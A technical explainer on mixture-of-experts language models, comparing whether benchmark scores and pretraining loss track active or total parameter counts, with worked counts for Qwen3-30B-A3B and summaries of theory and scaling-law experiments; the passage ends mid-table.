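# Active and Total Parameters in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models: Which One Benchmark Scores Follow

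## How a mixture-of-experts model comes to have two sizes

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model that uses only some of its parameters to process each token (a word or a fragment of one). Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. A dense model, the older and simpler design, uses every parameter on every token, so one count is enough. An MoE model needs two counts, one of all the parameters it stores (total parameters) and one of those it uses on a given token (active parameters).

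Developers often put both the total and active parameter counts in a model's name. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) explains that 57B-A14B means 57 billion parameters in total and 14 billion active for each token. The active share varies considerably between models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists recent models ranging from 550B-A55B, which uses a tenth of its parameters on each token, to 125B-A6B, which uses about a twentieth. Anyone relating benchmark scores to model size therefore has to choose which count to use. A common view is that scores follow the active count.

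### Inside one layer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. An MoE layer keeps the attention and replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts.

A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x. A small learned component, the router, computes one score for each expert from x. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the others do nothing for this token. Each selected expert turns x into an output, and the layer adds the outputs together, giving each a weight that depends on its expert's score. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka puts it in one line:

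MoE(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. The router chooses experts separately for each token in every layer, so neighboring tokens can go to different experts. Raschka notes that the experts do not divide neatly into subjects such as mathematics or grammar, and their specialties can overlap.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest then learn little. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a training penalty that grows as tokens are spread less evenly across the experts. Without this penalty, a model could store a hundred experts and have trained only ten, so its total parameter count would mean much less. Some designs also include shared experts, which run for every token and so belong in both the active and total counts.

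In a small example from Raschka, a model has S parameters in its shared portions (attention, embeddings and so on) and eight experts of P parameters each, of which the router selects two. The model has S + 8P parameters in total and S + 2P active parameters. The activation ratio, which is active parameters divided by total parameters, is always more than the two-eighths of experts selected, because both counts include S.

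### Counting one model

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a convenient model for counting parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 48 layers, each with 128 experts, of which 8 are selected for each token, and no shared experts. A copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face shows that the model represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers and that each expert has an internal width of 768. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists the same settings.

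Each expert consists of three 2,048 × 768 matrices, or 4.72 million parameters. Across 48 layers, 128 experts per layer total 28.99 billion parameters, while 8 per layer total 1.81 billion. Attention has 32 query heads and 4 key-value heads of width 128, which add 18.9 million parameters per layer. The other large components are two embedding tables, one that turns input tokens into numbers and one that turns numbers back into token probabilities at the output. EasyDeL, an open-source library, defaults to 151,936 vocabulary entries and separate input and output tables for this architecture, so each table holds 0.31 billion parameters.

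| Part of the model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28.99 | 1.81 |
| Attention | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Routers and normalization | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Input embedding table | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Output embedding table | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 30.53 | 3.35 |

Qwen's model card for an updated version of the same network lists 30.5 billion parameters in total, 29.9 billion without embeddings, and 3.3 billion activated. The first two figures match the count. The third evidently includes both embedding tables and is rounded down from 3.35 billion, since leaving out the input table would give 3.04 billion and leaving out both would give 2.73 billion. Including the tables adds 2% to the total but almost a quarter to the active count, and developers do not all count the same way.

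The experts hold 95% of this model's parameters but only a little over half of the parameters it uses on a token, so its activation ratio is 11% even though it selects 6.25% of its experts.

Papers on MoE models usually discuss this ratio under the name of sparsity, and they define it in incompatible ways. For Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, sparsity is the share of experts that the router does not select. They warn that the active count cannot be calculated directly from it, because attention and the other shared parts are never sparse. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, use the share of all parameters that are inactive. Li and colleagues divide total feed-forward parameters by active ones, which gives a multiple instead of a percentage. Even "activation ratio" needs checking: *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*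 (2026) counts it in experts, so that 4 experts out of 128 make a ratio of 1/32. Applied to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the definitions give these values:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Activation ratio by parameters (the meaning used here) | 11% |
| Activation ratio by experts, as in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* | 6.25% |
| Sparsity by parameters, as in Sarkar and colleagues | 89% |
| Sparsity by experts, as in Abnar and colleagues | 93.75% |
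| Total over active feed-forward parameters, as in Li and colleagues | 16 |

### Computation per token

The active count matters mainly because it tracks how much arithmetic the model does. Each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes roughly 2 × active parameters in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses this rule, and divides only the feed-forward parameters by the sparsity factor, since every token uses the attention and output weights. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rule gives between 6 and 7 billion operations per token. The lower figure is more accurate because it leaves out the input embedding table, which is only a lookup and needs no multiplication. A dense model with the same total would need about 61 billion. For training, which also requires computing corrections to the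 weights, Abnar and colleagues estimate the total FLOP as 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The rule leaves out the operations attention uses to compare a token with earlier tokens, which involve no weights. Their number grows with the length of the text. This model has 48 layers and 32 heads of width 128, so attention needs about 0.8 million operations for each earlier token. At roughly 7,700 tokens, these equal the 6 billion operations from the weights. The model accepts up to 262,144 tokens, according to its model card. Two models with the same active parameter count can therefore differ a lot in computation on long documents.

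The active count also leaves out memory. Every expert has to be stored, whether or not it is used, and a server that handles many tokens at once will need most of them. *Inference economics of language models* gives a formula for the average number of experts a batch uses. If routing is even and each token is routed independently, a batch of 32 tokens uses about 112 of the 128 experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that batch size, the amount of arithmetic still depends on the active count, but the amount of data read from memory is close to what the total count implies.

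Speed also depends on the hardware. Sarkar and colleagues point out that two designs with the same predicted quality can differ several-fold in training speed, partly because tokens must move between the chips that hold different experts. The active count is therefore a fair guide to how much arithmetic a model does on short texts, but a poor guide to its speed or cost.

### The claim and its rivals

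Researchers judge the effect of size by pretraining loss and by performance on downstream tasks. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of ordinary text, and lower is better. A downstream task is a benchmark, such as a set of mathematics or factual questions, that researchers give the model after training.

To measure the effect of size, researchers often compare models within a family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer released in one generation with similar data and methods. Plotting loss or score against size gives a scaling curve. The size axis is normally logarithmic, so each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, and the curve's steepness can be given in points per decade, the percentage points gained for each tenfold increase. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 14.8 points per decade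 for the dense Qwen3.5 models on its 899-question knowledge benchmark, compared with 7.6 for the previous generation. At 14.8 points per decade, doubling the size adds about 4.5 points.

For dense models nobody has to ask which size is meant. For MoE models there are three positions. Scores may follow active parameters, or total parameters, or some combination of the two that varies with the task. A simple formula covers all of them:

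score = a + b · log₁₀(active) + c · log₁₀(total)

If only the active count matters, c is zero, and if only the total matters, b is zero. If both matter, b and c are both positive, and their values vary by benchmark. Factual recall might depend more on the total, and multi-step reasoning more on the active count. In a dense model the two counts are equal, so its slope is b + c. We can therefore convert a mixture-of-experts model's two counts into a dense-equivalent size, which is the size of the dense model in the same family that would get the same score. This size is a weighted geometric mean of the two counts, with weight c / (b + c) on the total.

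The clearest test changes one count while holding the other nearly fixed. For example, one could train two variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B from scratch on the same data. The first would have 256 experts in each layer and still select 8, which nearly doubles the total parameter count but barely changes the active count. The second would keep 128 experts but select 16, which raises the active count without changing the total.

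| Scores follow | 256 experts, 8 selected (total 30.5B → 59.5B, active about the same) | 128 experts, 16 selected (active 3.35B → 5.16B, total the same) |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | No change | Score rises |
| Total parameters | Score rises | No change |
| A combination | Score rises, more on some tasks than on others | Score rises, more on some tasks than on others |

Researchers have run experiments of both kinds, mostly on much smaller models. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) varied the pool from 2 to 256 experts while keeping the number activated fixed. One control in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* raised the number activated from 2 to 4 while keeping the pool fixed at 64.

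Published comparisons of finished models are messier, and they differ on which parameter count to use. Jin and colleagues plot MoE models against active parameters. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, plots the scores of nine open models against total parameters and finds a correlation of 0.82. This is weak evidence that scores follow total rather than active parameters, because models with large totals usually have large active counts too. Size also doesn't explain all the differences in that sample. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 3.5 points above Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters, a gain that *JFinBench* attributes to further training after pretraining.

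*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) plots each MoE model twice, once at its total parameter count and once at its active count. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal state, here to tell true statements from false ones. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the probe's error is 0.044. The trend among dense Qwen3.5 models predicts 0.028 at the MoE model's total size and 0.089 at its active size, so the measured error falls between the two, somewhat nearer the prediction for total size. Interpolating on logarithmic axes gives a dense-equivalent size of around 13 billion parameters, or a weight of about 0.6 on the total. This is only one model, and probe error is different from a benchmark score, but it is the kind of result the combined view predicts.

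### Three models on two axes

Using active instead of total parameters as the axis changes the shape of an MoE family's scaling curve only if the activation ratio varies within the family, as it does in Qwen3.5. If the ratio were the same for every model, the switch would shift every point left by the same distance.

The smallest of its three MoE models, 35B-A3B, routes each token to 8 of 256 experts plus a shared one, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). Qwen's card for the largest, 397B-A17B, lists 10 of 512 plus a shared one. Developers have reason to stretch the total like this, since extra experts add storage but almost no arithmetic. From the smallest model to the largest, total parameters grow 11.3 times and active parameters only 5.7 times. Most of the difference comes in the last step:

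| Model | Activation ratio | Step from the previous model, total axis | Step from the previous model, active axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B | 8.6% | | |
| 122B-A10B | 8.2% | 0.54 decades | 0.52 decades |
| 397B-A17B | 4.3% | 0.51 decades | 0.23 decades |

These figures use the rounded parameter counts in the model names, and the rounding is coarse for the smallest model. A model with 3.4 billion active parameters would also be labeled A3B, and starting from that count would reduce the growth in active parameters to 5 times. The last step would still be much shorter on the active axis than on the total axis.

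If scores rise by exactly 10 points for each tenfold increase in active parameters, the middle model gains 5.2 points over the smallest, and the largest gains 2.3 over the middle one. Plotted against total parameters, the same scores rise by 9.6 points per tenfold increase and then by 4.5, which looks much like diminishing returns. If scores instead rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in total parameters, the gains are 5.4 and 5.1 points. Plotted against active parameters, the slope then increases from about 10 points per tenfold increase to 22.

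## Theory: what stored parameters and computation per token can each do

Parameters can store information, such as a person's date of birth, and they can take part in the computation that turns an input into an answer. In an MoE model, the experts that the router doesn't select for a token still store information but take no part in processing that token. Scores should therefore follow total parameters on any tasks limited by storage, and active parameters on any tasks limited by computation.

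### Facts per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models store per parameter. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, with details drawn at random, and trained models on them from scratch. A model cannot guess random details from general knowledge, so they could use its accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must store, then divide that by its parameter count.

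Capacity was about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes and shapes when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it fell to about 1 bit. Even models with no feed-forward layers came close to 2 bits after enough training. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but compressing to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the sizes of closed models from their factual recall, they separated unintended memorization (what a model retains about its particular training data) from generalization (what it learns about the patterns behind that data). Their figure measures something different from Allen-Zhu and Li's, which counts only facts that a model can reproduce. In both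 cases, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

Storage capacity in MoE models seems to depend much more on total parameters than on active ones. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Their capacity was 1.3 times lower than that of dense models with the same total. If capacity followed active parameters, it would have been about 11 times lower. If dense-equivalent size is treated as a weighted geometric mean of total and active parameters, this result gives the total a weight of about 0.9. Allen-Zhu and Li note that MoE models often do worse than dense models with the same total, and conclude that a lack of storage is probably not the reason.

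The biographies also show how many facts a given total could hold. Choosing one of V equally likely values takes log₂ V bits:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Sum | | 46.59 |

At 2 bits each, the 30.5 billion parameters of Qwen3-30B-A3B would hold 61 billion bits, or 47 billion after the 1.3-fold reduction for MoE models. That is enough for the details of about 1 billion people, or 5 billion separate facts, not counting the names. A dense model with 3.35 billion parameters, the number active in Qwen3-30B-A3B, could hold the details of about 144 million people. The MoE figure assumes the reduction is the same with 128 experts as with 32, which Allen-Zhu and Li did not test.

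Real training falls well short of this ceiling. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and presented each useful fact 100 times, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold. When they marked the useful text with a special token, it fell only twofold. A model's factual knowledge therefore depends heavily on its training data as well as its size. It is also unclear how often capacity limits what a model knows. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold. But Lu and colleagues (2024) estimate that memorizing every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data.

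### Paths through a graph

The case for active parameters rests on tasks that require computation. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) study problems about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Their main problem is to decide whether a path of exactly two edges joins two given vertices, that is, whether they share a neighbor. The limit they prove for this problem also applies to finding shortest paths, detecting cycles and deciding whether a graph is connected.

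The theorem concerns a transformer with a single layer. Its width m is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token (2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B), and it has H attention heads. For the model to solve the problem on every graph with |V| vertices, given as a sequence of N tokens,

m × H must be at least of the order of |V| / log N

A known result about communication explains why the number of experts doesn't appear in this condition. Suppose Alice knows only the neighbors of the start and Bob knows only the neighbors of the destination. To find out whether their lists overlap, they must in the worst case exchange about as many bits as there are vertices. A one-layer transformer combines information from different tokens only in attention, which passes on m × H numbers of about log N bits each. If these hold too few bits, whichever expert the router then chooses will lack the information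 needed to find the answer.

A dense model of width |V| with one attention head can solve the problem. It represents each token as a vector with one entry per vertex, so an edge from the start or the destination to vertex i puts a 1 in entry i. Attention then averages these vectors over the tokens. If both the start and the destination connect to vertex i, entry i of the average is twice as large as if only one does, and a threshold detects the difference.

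An MoE model of the same width could do this too, because the limit is on width. But a dense layer of width m has on the order of m² parameters, while an MoE layer of that width with K experts has on the order of K × m², so at equal total parameters the MoE model is narrower by a factor of √K. With 64 experts, it has an eighth of the dense model's width. Once K exceeds the order of (log N)², a dense model can handle some graphs that an MoE model with the same total cannot.

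The theorem supports the active count only indirectly. Widening a model raises its active count, but so does selecting more experts per token, which changes neither the width nor the attention heads. If Qwen3-30B-A3B selected 16 experts instead of 8, its active parameters would rise by about half, but the theorem gives no reason to expect an improvement.

### Why experts help with memorization

To study memorization, Jelassi and colleagues give each of n random sequences an arbitrary label of +1 or −1 and ask how many parameters a one-layer model needs to reproduce every label. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the sequences, and each setting of a model's parameters represents only one function. A dense model therefore needs about n parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

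An MoE model also needs about n parameters in total, but it can divide them among its experts. In the proof, the router sorts the sequences by the signs of a few of their coordinates, which gives each of K experts about n/K sequences to memorize. The active count is about n/K for the selected expert plus K × m for the router. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a billion sequences and a width of 1,000, a model with 1,000 experts would need about 2 million active parameters, while a dense model would need about a billion.

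### Phone books and shortest paths

Jelassi and colleagues then trained 12-layer models on one task of each kind. The dense models had widths from 256 to 1,024. The MoE models had widths of 256 or 512 and 8 to 64 experts, of which the router selected 2.

In the memorization task, the models learned phone books that paired five-letter names with eight-digit numbers. The phone books had between 100,000 and 3 million entries, and a model's score was the size of the largest phone book it could recall with at least 90% accuracy. MoE models matched dense models with the same total number of parameters, regardless of how many were active. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times that many parameters.

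In the reasoning task, the models trained on a million examples and then had to write out the shortest path between two vertices in new 50-vertex graphs. Adding experts did little to improve accuracy, which followed the active parameter count more closely than the total.

The phone-book test probably measures how much a model memorizes in a short training run more than its total capacity. Training made at most 15 passes over each phone book. The phone numbers in the largest book contain about 80 million bits, or only 0.2 bits per parameter for a 420-million-parameter model.

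The shortest-path test cannot separate the effect of width from that of active parameters. All the MoE models had the same depth and selected two experts, so only width changed the number of active parameters. The theorem doesn't explain the result either, because a width of 50 is enough to solve the two-edge problem on a graph of 50 vertices, and even the narrowest models had a width of 256. Something else must have limited these models, perhaps the difficulty of learning the method from examples.

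### When the model writes out its steps

The theorem applies to a model that answers immediately. Many current models first write out intermediate steps, and each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. Jelassi and colleagues cite several studies of how this can extend what transformers compute, but their proof doesn't cover it.

The strict limit no longer holds when the model writes tokens before answering, because each one gives attention another chance to pass on m × H numbers. If the model writes T tokens, the argument about Alice and Bob requires only that T × m × H reach the order of |V| / log N. This is an informal extension of the proof. A narrow model could use the extra steps to take the vertices one at a time, check whether both the start and the destination connect to each, and write down the result. It therefore needs more steps than a wide one. The condition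 still does not include the number of experts, so adding experts does not reduce the minimum number of steps.

The limit is also weaker in models with many layers, because the experts in one layer change the input to the next layer's attention. The proof covers only one layer. The shortest-path test is some evidence that the pattern extends further, since its models had 12 layers and generated the path token by token, though without writing out intermediate steps first.

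### Error after a limited number of examples

Even if a model could represent the right answer, it still has to learn it from a finite amount of data. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives a limit on the error that remains after training on n examples. The derivation assumes that the correct output is a smooth function of the input, with β measuring how smooth. It also assumes that the inputs vary in only d independent directions, even though each consists of many more numbers. The average squared error is then at most of the order of

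N_act^(−2β/d) + N_act / n + R_route / n

where N_act is the number of active parameters.

The first term is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data because a finite model can only approximate the function. It falls as the number of active parameters grows, but more slowly when d is large. With β = 1 and d = 32, doubling the active parameters lowers it by about 4%.

The second term is the estimation error. A model with more adjustable parameters needs more examples to set them accurately, so this term rises with the active count and falls with the number of examples.

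The third term, R_route, accounts for learning where to send each token. It equals L × ℓ × k × log(eM/k) for a model with L layers that reads ℓ tokens at a time and selects k of M experts in each layer. This is an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of ways to assign experts to a text. R_route grows slowly with the number of experts because M appears only inside the logarithm. With 4 experts selected, going from 16 experts to 64 raises it by 58%.

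A larger model reduces the first term and increases the second, so for a given amount of data there is a best size. Leaving routing aside, it lies where the two terms are of the same order:

N_act^(−2β/d) = N_act / n, which gives N_act = n^(d/(2β+d))

Substituting this size into either term gives an error of n^(−2β/(2β+d)). The data-scaling exponent, 2β/(2β+d), determines how quickly error falls as data grows. For β = 1 and d = 32 it is 0.059, so ten times as much data lowers the error by about 13%.

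Zoubeirou a Mayaki estimated d at about 32 for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured a data-scaling exponent of 0.058 in small MoE models. The theory matches that exponent, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because β was chosen to fit. A separate comparison based on model size favors a β of about 0.5, which would predict a data-scaling exponent of 0.030.

### Why the total nearly disappears from the bound

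Zoubeirou a Mayaki also considers a model in which each expert covers one small region of the inputs, so the approximation error depends on the total number of experts, M, and falls as M^(−2β/d). The bound instead uses the number of active parameters, which gives a lower error because a model has perhaps hundreds of experts but billions of active parameters.

The total parameter count drops out of the estimation term because Zoubeirou a Mayaki's proof first fixes one assignment of experts to layers and positions "for all inputs", which leaves only N_act parameters to learn. The proof then allows for every possible assignment, and the logarithm of the number of assignments becomes R_route. Zhao, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, had already derived a bound for binary classification in which the number of experts enters only through a logarithm.

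A real router sends different inputs to different experts, and training has to set the parameters of all of them. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, account for this and find that estimation error grows with the total parameters of all experts divided by the sample size n. For linear experts, they also prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. The error depends on every expert's parameters because each expert learns from only part of the data. If Qwen3-30B-A3B routes tokens evenly, for example, each expert trains on a sixteenth of them. This analysis is more convincing than one that assumes a fixed assignment, which leaves out the main thing a router does.

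The correction raises the error but leaves the exponent unchanged. Suppose the second term is N_total / n and the activation ratio stays at ρ. Balancing the terms as before gives an error of (ρn)^(−2β/(2β+d)), as though the model had only a fraction ρ of its data. For a ratio of 11%, with β = 1 and d = 32, the error is about 14% higher. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two different settings. In both versions of the second term, extra parameters increase the error, so neither version explains how a larger pool of experts could improve a model.

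### From theorems to scores

When the number of selected experts is fixed, adding experts to the pool can only raise the upper bound on error. A larger pool can still help in practice, as Zoubeirou a Mayaki's own experiments show. Validation loss (prediction error on text kept out of training) did increase with the routing term in models that stored up to 8 experts for each one selected, but the effect reversed with larger pools. With 4 experts selected, increasing the pool from 16 to 64 experts cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, probably because the experts specialized. These gains are compatible with the bound, which only limits how large the error can be.

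Results from larger training runs also depart from the theory. The balancing argument implies a fixed relation between the rates at which loss falls with active parameters and with data. Zoubeirou a Mayaki checked this relation against exponents that Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025) had fitted to their own models. With one expert, the data exponent was 28% higher than predicted. With 32 experts it was nearly twice the prediction, so the active count became a worse guide as the number of experts grew.

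The impossibility theorem has a different weakness. It shows that some graphs defeat a narrow model, but benchmark questions may never include such cases.

Most benchmarks also mix the two abilities. To say when a scientist's university was founded, a model has to recall the university, recall the founding date, and connect the two. A mathematics problem may require recalling an identity as well as doing several steps of algebra. Storage can replace computation, since a model that has memorized the answer to a common subproblem doesn't have to work it out. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose two extremes, but they found a similar division when they pretrained ordinary language models.

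The theory also gives no values for b and c, the points a score gains from a tenfold increase in active and total parameters respectively. A model with ten times the total parameters might store ten times as many facts, but its score depends on which facts the benchmark tests. If these are well-known facts that a small model already stores, the extra capacity will add few points.

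## Training experiments scored by pretraining loss

The most direct way to measure the effect of each parameter count is to train many small models, changing one count at a time, and record the loss. Loss suits this work because it has little noise. When Li and colleagues repeated training runs with five random seeds, the loss hardly changed, while benchmark scores varied somewhat. Researchers then use the results to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's size, experts and number of training tokens.

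### An early law in which experts lose their value

Clark and colleagues, in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), trained MoE models of many sizes on a fixed amount of data. They expressed the value of routing as an effective parameter count, which is a dense-equivalent size based on loss instead of a benchmark score. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, restate their formula as

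L = a · Ê^δ · N_act^(α + γ ln Ê)

where L is the loss, N_act is the number of active parameters and Ê is an adjusted count of the experts. The exponents α and δ are negative, so loss falls as either count grows. But γ is positive, which means that a model with more experts gains less from each increase in active size. The curves for dense and MoE models therefore converge, and Clark and colleagues concluded that routing is more efficient only up to a certain size.

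Later researchers traced much of this fading to the design of the experiments. According to Abnar and colleagues, a 2024 study of fine-grained experts attributed it to fixing the number of training tokens and the size of each expert. When both varied in that study, MoE models could beat dense models at any compute budget. *Towards Greater Leverage*, by the Ling team at Ant Group, reports that for a given amount of compute, an MoE model does best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than a dense model, so a fixed dataset tends to leave the MoE models undertrained.

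### A law that includes training data

Ludziejewski and colleagues added the number of training tokens, D, to the formula:

L = a · Ê^δ · N_act^(α + γ ln Ê) + b · Ê^ω · D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

The first term is the loss from limited model size, and the second is the loss from limited data. The law was fitted to 270 training runs of models with up to 5 billion total parameters.

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
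|---|---|---|
| a, b | Overall scale of the size term and the data term | 35.91, 35.98 |
| α, β | How fast loss falls with active parameters and with tokens | −0.1889, −0.1775 |
| δ, ω | How experts change the scale of each term | −0.2285, 0.5529 |
| γ, ζ | How experts change the speed at which each term falls | 0.0098, −0.0259 |
| c | Loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable | 1.3637 |

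The adjusted count Ê comes from the actual number of experts, E:

1/Ê = 1 / (E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)⁻¹) + 1/E_max

With the fitted values E_start = 2.07 and E_max = 290, Ê is 2.07 for a dense model and 29.7 for a model with 32 experts. Ê never exceeds 290, however many experts a model has, so adding experts has diminishing returns under the formula.

For a fixed number of experts, the law reduces to a simpler one. Ludziejewski and colleagues publish the reduced coefficients, which for 1 and 32 experts are:

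Dense: L = 30.364 · N_act^(−0.1817) + 53.984 · D^(−0.1965) + 1.3637

32 experts: L = 16.542 · N_act^(−0.1557) + 234.67 · D^(−0.2652) + 1.3637

In these models the router selects one expert per token, and each expert is as large as the feed-forward network it replaces, so adding experts leaves the active parameter count unchanged. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained one design with 321 million active parameters at every expert count from 1 to 32, on up to 16 billion tokens. At 16 billion tokens, the dense formula gives a loss of 0.8644 + 0.5335 + 1.3637 = 2.762, and the formula for 32 experts gives 0.7837 + 0.4617 + 1.3637 = 2.609. The last column below shows the size of a dense model that would reach the same loss on the same data.

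| Experts | Total parameters (billions) | Predicted loss | Dense-equivalent size (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 2.762 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 2.737 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 2.709 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.38 | 2.676 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 2.59 | 2.642 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 5.00 | 2.609 | 0.94 |

Loss depends on both the active and the total parameter count. Every row has the same active count, yet the losses differ by much more than the law's typical error, which is about 0.004 on runs held out of the fit. The last model has 5 billion total parameters but a dense-equivalent size of only 0.94 billion, which implies a weight of about 0.4 on the total.

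Each added parameter lowers the loss by less as the number of experts grows. Going from 1 expert to 2 adds 0.15 billion parameters and lowers the loss by 0.025, while going from 16 to 32 adds 2.4 billion and lowers it by 0.033.

The law also reproduces the fading that Clark and colleagues found. In the size term, the advantage of 32 experts over a dense model shrinks as the active count grows and disappears at roughly 14 billion. In the data term, 32 experts have an advantage once training passes about 2 billion tokens, and this advantage is proportionally larger in longer runs. The outcome depends on which of the two grows faster:

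| Active parameters | Tokens | Dense loss | Loss with 32 experts | Dense-equivalent size ÷ active size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 billion | 16 billion | 2.762 | 2.609 | 2.9 |
| 3.2 billion | 16 billion | 2.466 | 2.373 | 2.7 |
| 3.2 billion | 160 billion | 2.272 | 2.162 | 3.3 |

A model ten times larger benefits less from its experts than the small model does if it is trained on the same data, but more if the data also grows tenfold. The last two rows are extrapolations, because Ludziejewski and colleagues trained no model of that active size with 32 experts.

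### Fixed tokens or fixed compute

Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens, so a model with fewer active parameters can train on more tokens for the same compute. Experiments with a fixed compute budget are therefore easy to misread.

In one such experiment, Ludziejewski and colleagues compared models with 1, 2 and 4 experts, all with about 1.1 billion total parameters. Their list of runs includes three that used almost the same compute, about 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. The law predicts these losses:

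| Experts | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 12.0 | 2.619 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 18.7 | 2.608 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 31.0 | 2.601 |

Active parameters lower the loss here, but the extra tokens lower it slightly more, so the loss falls as the active count falls. A dense model trained on 31 billion tokens would reach a loss of about 2.523, well below that of the model with 4 experts, but it would need 2.6 times the compute. In the actual runs, the MoE models also reached a lower loss than the dense model for the same compute, even when the dense model trained past its most efficient length.

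Abnar and colleagues also fixed the compute budget, at five levels from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations. They varied total parameters and sparsity (the share of experts not selected), with seven sparsity levels from 0 to 98%. For each budget, they fitted a smooth surface that predicts loss from the logarithms of total parameters and of the share of experts selected, then looked for its lowest points.

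With no limit on total parameters, the sparsest models had the lowest loss at every budget. As sparsity increased, the total parameter count that gave the lowest loss rose and the corresponding active count fell. The benefit of sparsity did not shrink at larger budgets.

With total parameters fixed, however, loss fell and then rose again as sparsity increased, so an intermediate level was best. The best sparsity rose with model size and fell with budget. For models of up to about 500 million total parameters, a dense design was best at most budgets. The paper reverses the effect of budget in one summary point, but its fitted curves and two other passages indicate that a larger budget favors a denser model.

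The reason is that a small model with a large budget already trains on plenty of tokens. Making it sparser allows more tokens, but they add too little to make up for the lost computation per token. A large model on the same budget has too few tokens, so it gains from being sparser. Ludziejewski and colleagues find the same pattern when they limit memory. For a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, the best choice under their scaling law is 16 experts at a budget of 10²¹ operations, 4 at 10²² and a dense model at 10²³.

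### Efficiency leverage

The Ling team trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and measured the benefit of experts in compute instead of loss. Their metric, efficiency leverage, is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. At a leverage of 2, the MoE model needs half as much compute.

In their main experiment, the team fixed the size of the experts and the number selected, and increased the total number of experts from 2 to 256, so computation per token stayed the same. At every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, the model with 256 experts had the lowest loss. Unlike the fixed-total comparisons, this design isolates the effect of stored parameters, because active size and training tokens do not change with the number of experts.

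The team then fitted a law with three inputs. A is the share of experts in use, including any shared expert, C is the compute budget, and G is granularity, a measure of how finely a model divides its feed-forward capacity into experts. Here G is twice the model's width, also called the hidden width, divided by the internal width of one expert. With the fitted values, the law is approximately

leverage = (A + 0.0163)^p, where p = 1.23 − 0.0761 · log₁₀ C − 0.117 · log₂ G + 0.0167 · (log₂ G)²

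The bases of the logarithms are an inference. With these bases, the fitted values reproduce the team's own example, a leverage of just over 7 at 10²² operations with 3.1% of experts in use and a granularity of 12. Halving A at the same settings, which amounts to doubling the pool, has a smaller effect each time:

| Share of experts in use | Leverage | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
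| 12.4% | 3.6 | |
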